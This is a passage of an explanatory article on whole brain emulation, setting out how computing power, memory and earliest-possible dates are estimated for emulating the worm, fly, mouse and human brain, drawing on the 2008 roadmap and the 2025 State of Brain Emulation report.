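# Emulating nervous systems from worm to mammal: how the computing power and the dates are estimated for each species

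## What counts as emulating a nervous system?

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce a nervous system on a computer closely enough that the program behaves as the animal does, and for the same internal reasons. In science fiction, this is called "uploading". The best-known research plan is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008; "the 2008 roadmap"), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford and sets out the steps from scanning a brain to running the emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) revisits these steps for five animals: the roundworm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their motives range from basic neuroscience to testing psychiatric treatments on a model before trying them on patients.

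A neuron is a cell that handles electrical signals. It collects input on branches called dendrites and sends output along a fibre called the axon. The voltage across its membrane rises and falls as charged atoms pass through ion channels, which are proteins that open and close. In fish, flies and mammals, a neuron typically fires a spike when its voltage rises past a threshold. A spike is a brief, all-or-none pulse that travels down the axon. Other neurons send graded signals, which are voltages that vary smoothly with the input. Researchers believe that only a few of the worm's 300 neurons spike.

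Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Some pairs of cells also have gap junctions, which carry electrical current directly between them. These signals are fast, whereas neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and the many neuropeptides, alter how neurons respond for seconds or hours. Synapses also change with use, which is called plasticity. Some of these changes fade within seconds and others are permanent, and neuroscientists think plasticity underlies memory. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

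Two kinds of model let a computer simulate a neuron. Point neuron models ignore the cell's shape. The most common kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, works like a leaky capacitor. Incoming current charges it, the charge drains away, and if the voltage reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets. The voltage is the only variable that describes the cell. A compartment model divides the neuron into two to several thousand connected segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and calculates the current that flows between neighbours. The channels usually follow equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, based on experiments on the squid giant axon. Unlike a point neuron, a compartment model can reproduce how a single dendrite reacts to inputs that arrive together before the cell body registers anything, but it needs more computation per neuron. A still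 more detailed model could track individual atoms, but Zanichelli and colleagues think this is unrealistic even for one neuron, because such simulations typically cover nanoseconds or less, while many of the important processes in a channel take milliseconds.

### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor and memory so that the old software runs as it used to, but it does not reproduce the electronics of the chips. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains. They use "simulation" for something that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for something that also mimics the internal causes, at some suitable level of description.

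They also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and outputs that depend on that state. A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one matching of the two systems' states.

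No program could track a real brain indefinitely, because even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard than an exact match, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulated fly has to do something the original might well have done, given the same noise, but it need not turn left at the same instant.

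The definition in the 2025 report is similar. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it matches the outputs of a nervous system by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can pick up the writer's style and opinions and produce convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They explain that the language model fails because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and a great many different systems could have produced the same pages.

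The diary example also shows why a model's good performance is weak evidence of emulation. A model can do well on everything resembling its training data and still contain nothing like the original mechanism. Researchers can check for that mechanism only by testing the model in situations it was not fitted to, or by comparing its internal workings with the animal's.

The same program can be an emulation at one "chosen level" of detail and a simulation at the next one down. A network of point neurons may reproduce the causes of a fly's feeding response at the level of which cell excites which, but each point neuron only simulates a cell, since it gets the timing of spikes from a threshold rule and has no ion channels. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this and allow different levels in different parts of one model, but they concede that which properties are relevant is "a crucial issue". The many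 candidates include ion concentrations, receptor densities and the phosphorylation of proteins (a chemical tag that alters how they work), which Linssen and Koene (2025) mention as parts of a brain's state in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. As their title indicates, they would let tests of function guide the choice.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, in May 2026 that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, because they reproduce some human behaviour without the architecture behind it. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* also uses the word "simulation", but its standard is far more demanding. The simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as a real worm would, and keep doing so without its errors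 accumulating. A worm that passed this test would be a greater achievement than many models that technically qualify as emulations. Neuroscientists call any run of a neural model a simulation.

### The minimum requirements

To make the distinction usable, Zanichelli and colleagues introduce the term "minimal brain emulation". They grade models on seven scales: accuracy of the wiring, share of the neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity, realism of the individual neuron, neuromodulation and resolution in time. On the website that accompanies the report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, put the minimum into words. A model must

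- cover approximately all the neurons of the brain;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons;
- operate on the timescale of spikes.

This is a low bar in some respects. The list leaves out plasticity and neuromodulation, so a model that cannot form memories and has no dopamine system could meet it. The last item also fits the worm poorly, since most of its neurons do not appear to spike. In the 2025 report, "emulation" describes how a model is built, so a model that meets the minimum may still be a bad one. Its faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match the animal, has to be measured separately. This is a change from 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom counted an emulation as successful if it produced the same outward behaviour as the original.

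In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) sets out for general readers a stricter standard, which he calls "biologically faithful" emulation. It requires a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, neural and non-neural cell types, connections that grow and disappear, compartment models in place of point neurons, interacting neuromodulators, millisecond timing and a virtual body. A network of point neurons wired from a fly's connectome could pass the website's list but would certainly fail this one. Whether researchers have "emulated" an animal therefore depends on which list one uses.

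The definition of "whole brain" has also changed. In the September 2025 report, a model covers the whole brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. The website raises this to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, and the revised summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* applies the same 95% rule to recordings of brain activity. This change could disqualify the fly model that Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, built with colleagues in 2024. The model has about 127,400 neurons. If the fly brain has 140,000, the model includes 91% of them, which meets only the old threshold. If the fly brain has 130,000, the lower of the two counts in the report, the model includes 98% and meets both.

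### A map, recordings and a model that runs

Every emulation needs three inputs, and researchers must gather them in the right order because mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroys it.

Researchers therefore record activity first, while the animal is alive. Electrodes detect individual spikes with millisecond precision but reach only hundreds or thousands of cells at once. Calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, can follow up to about a million neurons in a mouse, but too slowly to separate individual spikes in many of them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two uses for the recordings. They supply values that the wiring leaves open, such as how readily a cell fires, and they provide a standard for checking the finished model. These uses need separate data, because comparing a model with the recordings it was fitted to does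 not test it independently.

The next step is to map the connections between neurons. Researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its errors in a slow process called proofreading. The resulting map, or connectome, records which cells connect and at how many places, but little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strong a connection is or how a cell responds to it.

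The last input is a runnable model, which combines equations for the neurons and synapses with the wiring from the map and remaining values from recordings or informed guesses. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that one can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence or behaviour, given a database of the low-level facts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If they are right, emulation is mainly a matter of collecting data and buying computers, and one can forecast it from trends in both. However, this approach depends on the database, and a connectome alone leaves much of it empty.

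The model also needs a body and an environment. The body delivers sensory signals and carries out the motor neurons' commands. Without it, the modeller has to invent the input and interpret the output. The environment matters because an animal's movements change what it senses next. Without it, the modeller cannot tell whether the model would find food or hold its place in a current.

### Five nervous systems in numbers

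The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and their website, except for the mouse's synapse total, which is their figure for density multiplied by their figure for volume.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*, adult) | 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish (5–7 days old) | about 100,000 | uncertain: no reliable count | 0.08 mm³ |
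| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse (adult) | about 70 million | uncertain: roughly 210–230 billion | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human (adult) | about 86 billion | uncertain: 100–1,000 trillion | 1.0–1.4 million mm³ |

The entries don't all cover the same parts of the animal. The worm's volume is that of its entire body, because its neurons lie along its whole length. Its synapse count depends on which connections are included. The original 1986 map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles. The fly's row covers only the brain. With the nerve cord, whose role is roughly that of a mammal's spinal cord, the male fly has about 166,000 neurons in 0.054 mm³.

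No one has counted the synapses in a whole mouse brain. The range in the table comes from multiplying a density of about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre by the brain's volume. This assumes that the density is the same everywhere, which is doubtful. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped densely is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 523 million synapses and some 120,000 neurons, but about 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum. Scaling up that cubic millimetre by number of neurons instead, at about 4,400 synapses each, would give some 300 billion synapses for the whole brain. These data reasonably support an estimate of 200 to 300 billion.

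The human range spans a factor of ten, and its lower end of 100 trillion synapses for the whole brain is hard to believe. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of 164 trillion, plus or minus 17%, for just the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Even the low end of that estimate is about 136 trillion.

From worm to mouse, the number of synapses grows faster than the number of neurons. The worm has about 20 synapses per neuron, the fly about 360 and the mouse 3,000 or more. The mouse has 500 times as many neurons as the fly, but at least 4,000 times as many synapses. For humans, the table is consistent with anything from 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron, so we can't tell from it whether a human neuron has more or fewer synapses than a mouse neuron.

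## How is the computing power for one species estimated?

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. To estimate how much a nervous system needs, researchers count the parts of the model and multiply:

computing power = number of elements × operations per update × updates per second

A parallel formula gives the memory:

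memory = number of elements × bytes per element

The elements are whatever the model keeps track of separately, which may be neurons, compartments or synapses. Each kind requires a different amount of computation, so the estimate calculates them separately and adds the results. The total is the computing speed needed to run the model in real time. A computer with a tenth of that speed could still run the model, taking ten seconds to simulate each second of brain activity, but it would need enough memory to hold the whole model.

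A spike lasts about a millisecond. To follow its course, most programs use a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, so they update every neuron and synapse 10,000 times per second.

Synapses usually account for most of the computation because there are so many of them. A mouse neuron has about 3,500. If each synapse takes five operations per time step, together they take 17,500, while the simplest neuron model takes about four. A more detailed neuron model changes this balance only if it has many compartments. One compartment with Hodgkin-Huxley channels takes about 120 operations per step, so a mouse neuron would need nearly 150 compartments to take as many operations as its synapses. A fly neuron, with about 360 synapses, would need 15. A worm neuron has only about 20 synapses, which together take fewer operations than a single compartment.

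### What a neuron and a synapse cost

Zanichelli and colleagues take the computing requirements of the common neuron models from two comparisons, one by Izhikevich in 2004 and one by Skocik and Long in 2014. The values in the last two rows of this table are multiples of Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 operations per millisecond for a single Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

| Neuron model | Operations per millisecond | What it leaves out |
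|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | ion channels, cell shape, bursts of spikes, shifting thresholds |
| Izhikevich | 10–40 with coarse time steps; hundreds or thousands with fine ones | ion channels, cell shape |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1 compartment | a few hundred to well over 1,000 | cell shape |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | about 6,000 | most of the cell's branches |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | about 1.2 million | the chemistry inside the cell |

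The Izhikevich model is a point neuron with a second variable, which represents the cell's recovery after a spike. A modeller can make it fire regularly, in bursts or in a rapid chatter by setting four parameters. It has no ion channels, so it can't show what happens when a drug blocks some of them. Its behaviour can also change with the length of the time step, and with steps short enough to prevent this, it may need as much computing power as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which does have channels.

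A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes a lot of computation to simulate because the model tracks the gates of the sodium and potassium channels as well as the voltage. This makes at least four variables, and the rates at which the gates open and close involve exponentials, each of which takes many operations. Adding compartments multiplies the computation again, but the model can then reproduce spikes that start in a dendrite or travel backwards into it from the cell body.

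Below the level of ion channels, the formula gives impractically large computing requirements. Molecular dynamics moves every atom in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, so one second of simulated time takes 10¹⁵ updates per atom. A cubic micrometre of water contains about 100 billion atoms. Simulating it in real time would require 10²⁶ FLOP/s even at one operation per atom per step, and real programs need far more. The supercomputer El Capitan manages about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The same volume of mouse cortex contains, on average, only half a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect molecular dynamics to help only indirectly, by supplying values for the ion channels in models that need less computing power.

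Much less has been published on the computation synapses need than on neurons, even though synapses account for a large share of the total. In the simplest model, a synapse is a fixed weight, and each arriving spike makes the receiving cell's current jump by that amount. Real synaptic currents rise and fall over milliseconds, and modellers often describe this curve with an "alpha function". A program can compute it from two stored numbers per synapse, using three multiplications and one addition per step, plus another addition to pass the current to the neuron. These add up to the figure of five operations.

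The Tsodyks-Markram model adds short-term plasticity. In the model, each spike uses up part of the synapse's resources, which then recover, so a rapid series of spikes has less and less effect. The extra variables might double the number of operations per step to ten. Still more detailed models follow the receptors as they open, close and stop responding, or the neurotransmitter as it diffuses across the gap, but researchers mostly use these to study one synapse at a time.

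### The two scenarios of the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate the computing power needed to run two models, and much of today's work falls between them in complexity. Their "simplified lower-bound" scenario combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with alpha-function synapses. The "illustrative moderately complex" scenario uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. They count the operations in each model's equations and multiply by the number of neurons and synapses in the worm, fly, mouse and human. They leave out the larval zebrafish, which lacks a reliable synapse count.

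They conclude that one modern GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, is fast enough for the worm or the fly. The mouse would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs and the human a large one, though no larger than the 100,000-GPU Colossus cluster that xAI had built by 2024. The website of Zanichelli and colleagues gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory for the mouse, and about 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes for the human. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons converts these figures into about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, if the neurons are modeled as simply as possible.

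The comparison with hardware is generous, because it uses the peak speed of GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic. Near −65 millivolts, a normal voltage for a neuron at or near rest, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.06 millivolts apart. A point neuron that is 5 millivolts above its resting voltage and leaks with a time constant of 20 milliseconds should lose 0.025 millivolts in a step of 0.1 milliseconds. The computer would round this loss to zero, so the neuron would never leak. Modellers can avoid this by rescaling the variables or using 32-bit numbers, but GPUs are many times slower at 32-bit arithmetic. Peak speed also assumes that the chip never waits for data, but in practice it does wait.

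Both scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, and therefore memory. Of all the omitted features, this one may require the most computation, because it affects every synapse. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens if the order is reversed. To apply this rule, the program has to keep a record of recent spikes and adjust the synapse's strength. The scenarios also leave out neuromodulators and glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround and support neurons. Neuromodulators act slowly, so a program could update them a few times a second instead of 10,000 times. They would probably add little computation, although the data needed to model them are hard to get.

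The estimates also exclude the computation needed to fit the model to recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for this because it varies too much with the model, the data and the method. Fitting the model could easily take more computation than using it afterwards. For example, 10,000 trial runs of ten seconds each add up to 28 hours of simulated activity, and 10,000 runs is not many for a model with millions of unknown values.

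### The fly and the mouse by hand

The calculations below use the point-neuron scenario because it is simple. They assume 40 operations per millisecond for each neuron, five operations per time step for each synapse, and 250 billion synapses for the mouse, the middle of the likely range.

| | Fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 × 40 × 1,000 = 5.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s | 70 million × 40 × 1,000 = 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
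| Synapses | 50 million × 5 × 10,000 = 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 250 billion × 5 × 10,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Total | about 2.5 teraFLOP/s | about 12.5 petaFLOP/s |

Each GPU in Colossus has a peak speed of about 1 petaFLOP/s. Emulating the fly would use 0.25% of one GPU, and emulating the mouse would use 13 GPUs. In both emulations, the neurons account for less than 1% of the computation.

Replacing the neurons with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley cells makes little difference to the total, because the synapses need most of the computing power. Each neuron then needs 150 times as much as before, or 6 million FLOP/s. The fly needs 8.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for its neurons and 5 × 10¹² for its synapses, at ten operations per step. The total is about 6 teraFLOP/s, slightly more than twice the earlier figure. The mouse needs about 25 petaFLOP/s, of which 0.4 petaFLOP/s is for neurons.

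The mouse needs ten times as much computing power per neuron as the fly, so a single per-neuron figure for all species is misleading. Schons gives such a figure in his guide for general readers, 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes for a neuron with its synapses. It's a handy rule of thumb, but it can be right for both the fly and the mouse only if its range covers the tenfold difference.

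An alpha-function synapse has two variables, which take up eight bytes of memory at 32 bits (four bytes) each. The fly's 50 million synapses therefore need 0.4 gigabytes, and the mouse's 250 billion need 2 terabytes, the upper end of the website's figure. However, this covers only the quantities that change while the model runs. The program must also store the strength of each synapse and the neuron it leads to. At four bytes each, these would double the mouse's total to 4 terabytes, enough to fill 14 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which hold 288 gigabytes each.

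Published figures for the fly vary far more than these sums do. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that emulating a fly brain takes 10⁹ FLOP/s with simple neurons and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. The higher figure appears to be a mistake. It is the product of 10⁹ FLOP/s, the estimate for the whole brain, and 1.2 million FLOP/s, the speed needed for one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. The speed for one neuron should be multiplied by the number of neurons instead, which gives 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about 7,000 times less.

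### Updating only when a spike arrives

A time-based program updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, even though a spike may arrive only a few times a second. In recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, neurons typically average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, and some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more during a task. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Because the synapse's current decays along a known curve, the program can calculate in one step how far it has decayed since the last one.

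At five spikes per second and ten operations per spike, a synapse needs 50 operations per second instead of 50,000. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron has no such shortcut, because no simple formula gives its voltage at a later time, so the computer has to calculate every step. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore change only the synapses in their event-driven estimates and keep the five-compartment neurons time-based.

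The next table gives the results for all four species in FLOP/s. In the event-driven columns, the point neurons still update every 0.1 milliseconds. The human estimates are ranges because the synapse count is uncertain.

| | Point neurons, time-based | Five compartments, time-based | Point neurons, event-driven synapses | Five compartments, event-driven synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ | – | – |
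| Fly | 2.5 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹² | 8 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Mouse | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Human | 5 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |

With point neurons, event-driven updating reduces the computing power needed by a factor of about 300 for the fly and 800 for the mouse. With five-compartment neurons, the reduction is a factor of 60 for the mouse but only 7 for the fly, because simulating the neurons themselves then takes the largest share of the computation.

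Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that computing requirements fall by several orders of magnitude in all four species, even with five-compartment neurons. For the fly, a hundredfold saving would require a synapse model that takes about 170 operations per step when time-based, which seems high for Tsodyks-Markram. The claim is hardest to accept for the worm, which has so few synapses per neuron that the five-compartment neurons take about three quarters of the computing power before any saving. The worm also has so few spiking neurons that there would be few events to wait for.

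The savings are also smaller in practice than in theory. GPUs work best when they apply the same operation to data stored side by side, but when many cells fire at once, the program has to spend time sorting spikes and fetching scattered synapses from memory. Gap junctions carry current all the time, so they need constant updates. Few of the GPU programs neuroscientists use support event-driven updating, though BrainPy has some of the necessary functions.

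Neuromorphic chips are designed to work this way, with circuits that imitate networks of spiking neurons. The largest system Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is 16 times as many neurons as a mouse has, but about half as many synapses.

### Two figures for the same mouse

The website's figure of 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for the mouse conflicts with the text of the 2025 report. In a figure caption, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron and around 0.1 petaFLOP/s in total, which is 50 to 100 times less. The memory estimate, 1 to 2 terabytes, is the same in both places. An essay by Schons contains a similar conflict. A footnote gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for the mouse, but the main text gives 1 to 10 million operations per second per neuron, or 0.07 to 0.7 petaFLOP/s for 70 million neurons.

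The most likely explanation is that the lower figure is event-driven and the higher one time-based. In the hand calculation, a mouse neuron with event-driven synapses needs 0.2 million FLOP/s as a point neuron and 6 million with five compartments, which is close to the caption's 0.3 to 4 million. The caption's figure almost certainly includes synapses, since a point neuron alone needs at most 0.04 million FLOP/s. The website's figure is equivalent to 70 to 140 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is closer to the roughly 180 million needed for a time-based point neuron with its synapses. The website's human figure, 10 exaFLOP/s for 86 billion neurons, works out to 116 million FLOP/s per neuron, so it seems to come from the same calculation as its mouse figure.

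This remains an inference, because the caption does not specify which kind of updating it assumes. Zanichelli and colleagues released the preprint in October 2025 and a final report "with complete data and figures" in January 2026. They refer readers to their *Data Repository* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2026) for the calculations, and tracing both figures back to the spreadsheets could settle the question. Until then, 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s is the safer estimate for a mouse model on GPUs, because few GPU programs are event-driven. The 0.1 petaFLOP/s estimate is reasonable only if the synapses are event-driven.

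### Why the human estimate runs from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰

The table's human estimates range from about 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, using only two neuron models. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap considers many more levels of detail, and its estimates for the human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for computing power and from 5 × 10¹⁵ bits (about 0.6 petabytes) to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for storage. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists three of the levels in between: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for one that includes the cells' electrophysiology, and 10²⁵ for one that also includes the metabolome, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry.

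The formula gives higher estimates for more detailed models. A brain of 100 trillion synapses, with one spike per second at each and ten operations per spike, needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Updating the same synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, at five operations each, raises this to 5 × 10¹⁸. If each of the 86 billion neurons has 5,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, the neurons need more computing power than the synapses, about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is still a twentieth of the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. Modelling molecules would add more elements to update, because every compartment contains many kinds, each with its own concentration and reactions.

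Better counts of synapses and spikes would not narrow the estimate much. The human synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the average firing rate by roughly the same factor. The other thirteen orders of magnitude of uncertainty come from not knowing which biological details an emulation needs to include.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Joseph Carlsmith for the view that two to five compartments per neuron are often enough to capture how dendrites and the cell body interact. If this is true of most neurons, and if their internal chemistry can be left out or updated slowly, the human estimate stays at or below about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which removes the upper ten orders of magnitude from the range. But Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that very detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron or more. A reduced model that matches a cell's response to current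 injected in a dish may also fail when thousands of inputs arrive across its dendrites, as in a living brain.

A more direct test would be to build a detailed model of a small animal, remove one feature at a time, and see when it gets worse at predicting new recordings and the effects of switching particular neurons on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting the data for this from worms, larval zebrafish and flies, measuring activity, wiring and molecules in the same individuals.

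Existing computers would be fast enough to run a fly model with 1,000 compartments per neuron. It needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, less than a fifth of the peak speed of one of the GPUs in Colossus. But the data to fill in its 140 million compartments is missing. A result from the fly model also might not apply to mammals, since a feature that makes no difference in a fly could matter in the large, heavily branched pyramidal cells of the mouse cortex.

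Researchers could at least measure the human synapse count soon. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest mapping tiny samples from many parts of the brain in several people. The existing evidence is contradictory. They cite a 2020 study by Wildenberg and colleagues, which found that neurons in the macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synapses than those of mice. If human neurons are similar to the macaque's, they should have a few thousand synapses each at most. But the estimate of 164 trillion synapses in the human neocortex, divided by its 16 billion neurons, gives about 10,000 each, more than twice the number per neuron in the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

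## How did the 2008 roadmap turn computing power into dates?

Sandberg and Bostrom did not predict when someone would emulate a brain. They calculated when a fixed sum of money would first buy a computer fast enough to run the emulation, and they labelled the result the "earliest year". The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a level of detail for the model.
2. Estimate the computing power that a human brain needs at that level in real time.
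3. Fix a budget, which in their tables is $1 million.
4. Extend the past growth of computing power per dollar into the future.
5. Read off the year in which the budget buys the required power.

For the first step, the roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from "computational modules" down to quantum states. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between 4, a network of spiking neurons, and 6, the metabolome. Two thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others thought early emulations might have to represent protein complexes, at level 8 or 9.

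The fourth step needs a growth rate, which Sandberg and Bostrom express as the time computing power per dollar takes to grow tenfold, called the tenfold time here. They use 3.7 years for supercomputers, which they consider optimistic, and 6.4 years for ordinary "commodity" computers, which they consider more cautious. The main rows of their table are below.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s for a human brain | Earliest year, supercomputers | Earliest year, commodity computers |
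|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology (compartments with ion channels) | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome (adds small molecules) | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteome (adds proteins) | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

From this, the roadmap concludes that full human emulations should be possible before mid-century if modelling electrophysiology is enough, and emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. Only the supercomputer column supports the date for humans, since the commodity column puts human emulation at the electrophysiology level in 2068.

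### Reworking the dates

The last two steps amount to one formula:

year = starting year + tenfold time × log₁₀(FLOP/s required ÷ FLOP/s the budget buys in the starting year)

By the roadmap's commodity formula, a dollar bought 2.33 million FLOP/s in 2007, so $1 million bought 2.33 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Emulating a human brain as a spiking neural network takes about 430,000 times as much, or 5.63 powers of ten. In the formula, computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years (6.36 before rounding), so $1 million would buy enough after 35.8 years, in late 2042. The same calculation reproduces all the other years in the commodity column.

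The same calculation does not reproduce the supercomputer column. That column starts from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached about 1 petaFLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. At that price, $1 million bought 10¹³ FLOP/s. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take five tenfold increases at 3.7 years each, which gives 2026, but the table has 2019. The column's dates all match a budget of $100 million instead. The error is clearest in the first row, which gives 2008 as the year for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a footnote names Roadrunner as the machine. With a budget of $1 million, the supercomputer dates would be 2026 for a spiking network, 2041 for electrophysiology and 2052 for the metabolome.

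The slip also causes an error in Sandberg and Bostrom's adjustment for a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend. They subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates, the time for three tenfold increases in computing power per dollar, as if those dates assumed a budget of $1 million. This would put a billion-dollar spiking emulation in 2008, but by their own prices $1 billion bought 10¹⁶ FLOP/s that year, a hundredth of what the model needs.

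Two of the computing requirements also contain errors. The spiking row lists 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 time steps per second. These multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the table gives 10¹⁸, which is too low. Correcting this moves the dates from 2019 to 2022 and from 2042 to 2049. The electrophysiology figure is too high. The row lists 10¹⁵ compartments at 1,000 operations per millisecond, close to the usual figure for a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, which gives 10²¹ FLOP/s. Getting the printed 10²² requires applying the 1,000 operations at each of 10,000 steps per second. With 10²¹, the electrophysiology dates would be around 2030 and 2062.

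None of these errors moves a date by more than eight years, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the requirement. Sandberg and Bostrom call their counts debatable but point out that a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years.

Errors in the tenfold time are not reduced in this way, because the formula multiplies it by the whole gap. The commodity figure of 6.4 years starts from a trend in instructions per dollar, which grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed grew a little more slowly than instruction speed, so the roadmap divides the 5.6 years by an exponent of 0.88. The roadmap's 95% range for the 5.6 years is 3.5 to 8.7. The table lists 2042 and 2068 as single dates, but applying the formula to that range gives 2029 to 2062 for the first and 2045 to 2102 for the second.

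A second table in the roadmap estimates dates for memory in the same way, assuming that the amount a dollar buys grows tenfold every 4.8 years. Emulating a human brain as a spiking neural network needs 8,000 terabytes, and including electrophysiology raises this to 10,000. $1 million would buy either amount in 2019. Including the metabolome needs a million terabytes, which the same sum would buy in 2029. For electrophysiology and less detailed emulations, memory becomes affordable many years before processing power, and Sandberg and Bostrom regard processing as the more serious problem.

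Zanichelli and colleagues now report that mammal-sized simulations are mainly limited by memory capacity and the speed at which chips exchange data. The 2008 roadmap had a hint of this in an appendix. Memory per dollar grew tenfold in 4.8 years, but fetching an item from memory took 18.9 years to become ten times faster. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that capacity was growing faster than access speed, and suggested splitting an emulation across more processors, each with its own memory. But they did not account for access speed when they estimated the dates.

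### From humans to other species

The roadmap has no separate table for animals. It dates them by subtracting years from the human date, on the assumption that the computing power a brain needs is proportional to its number of synapses:

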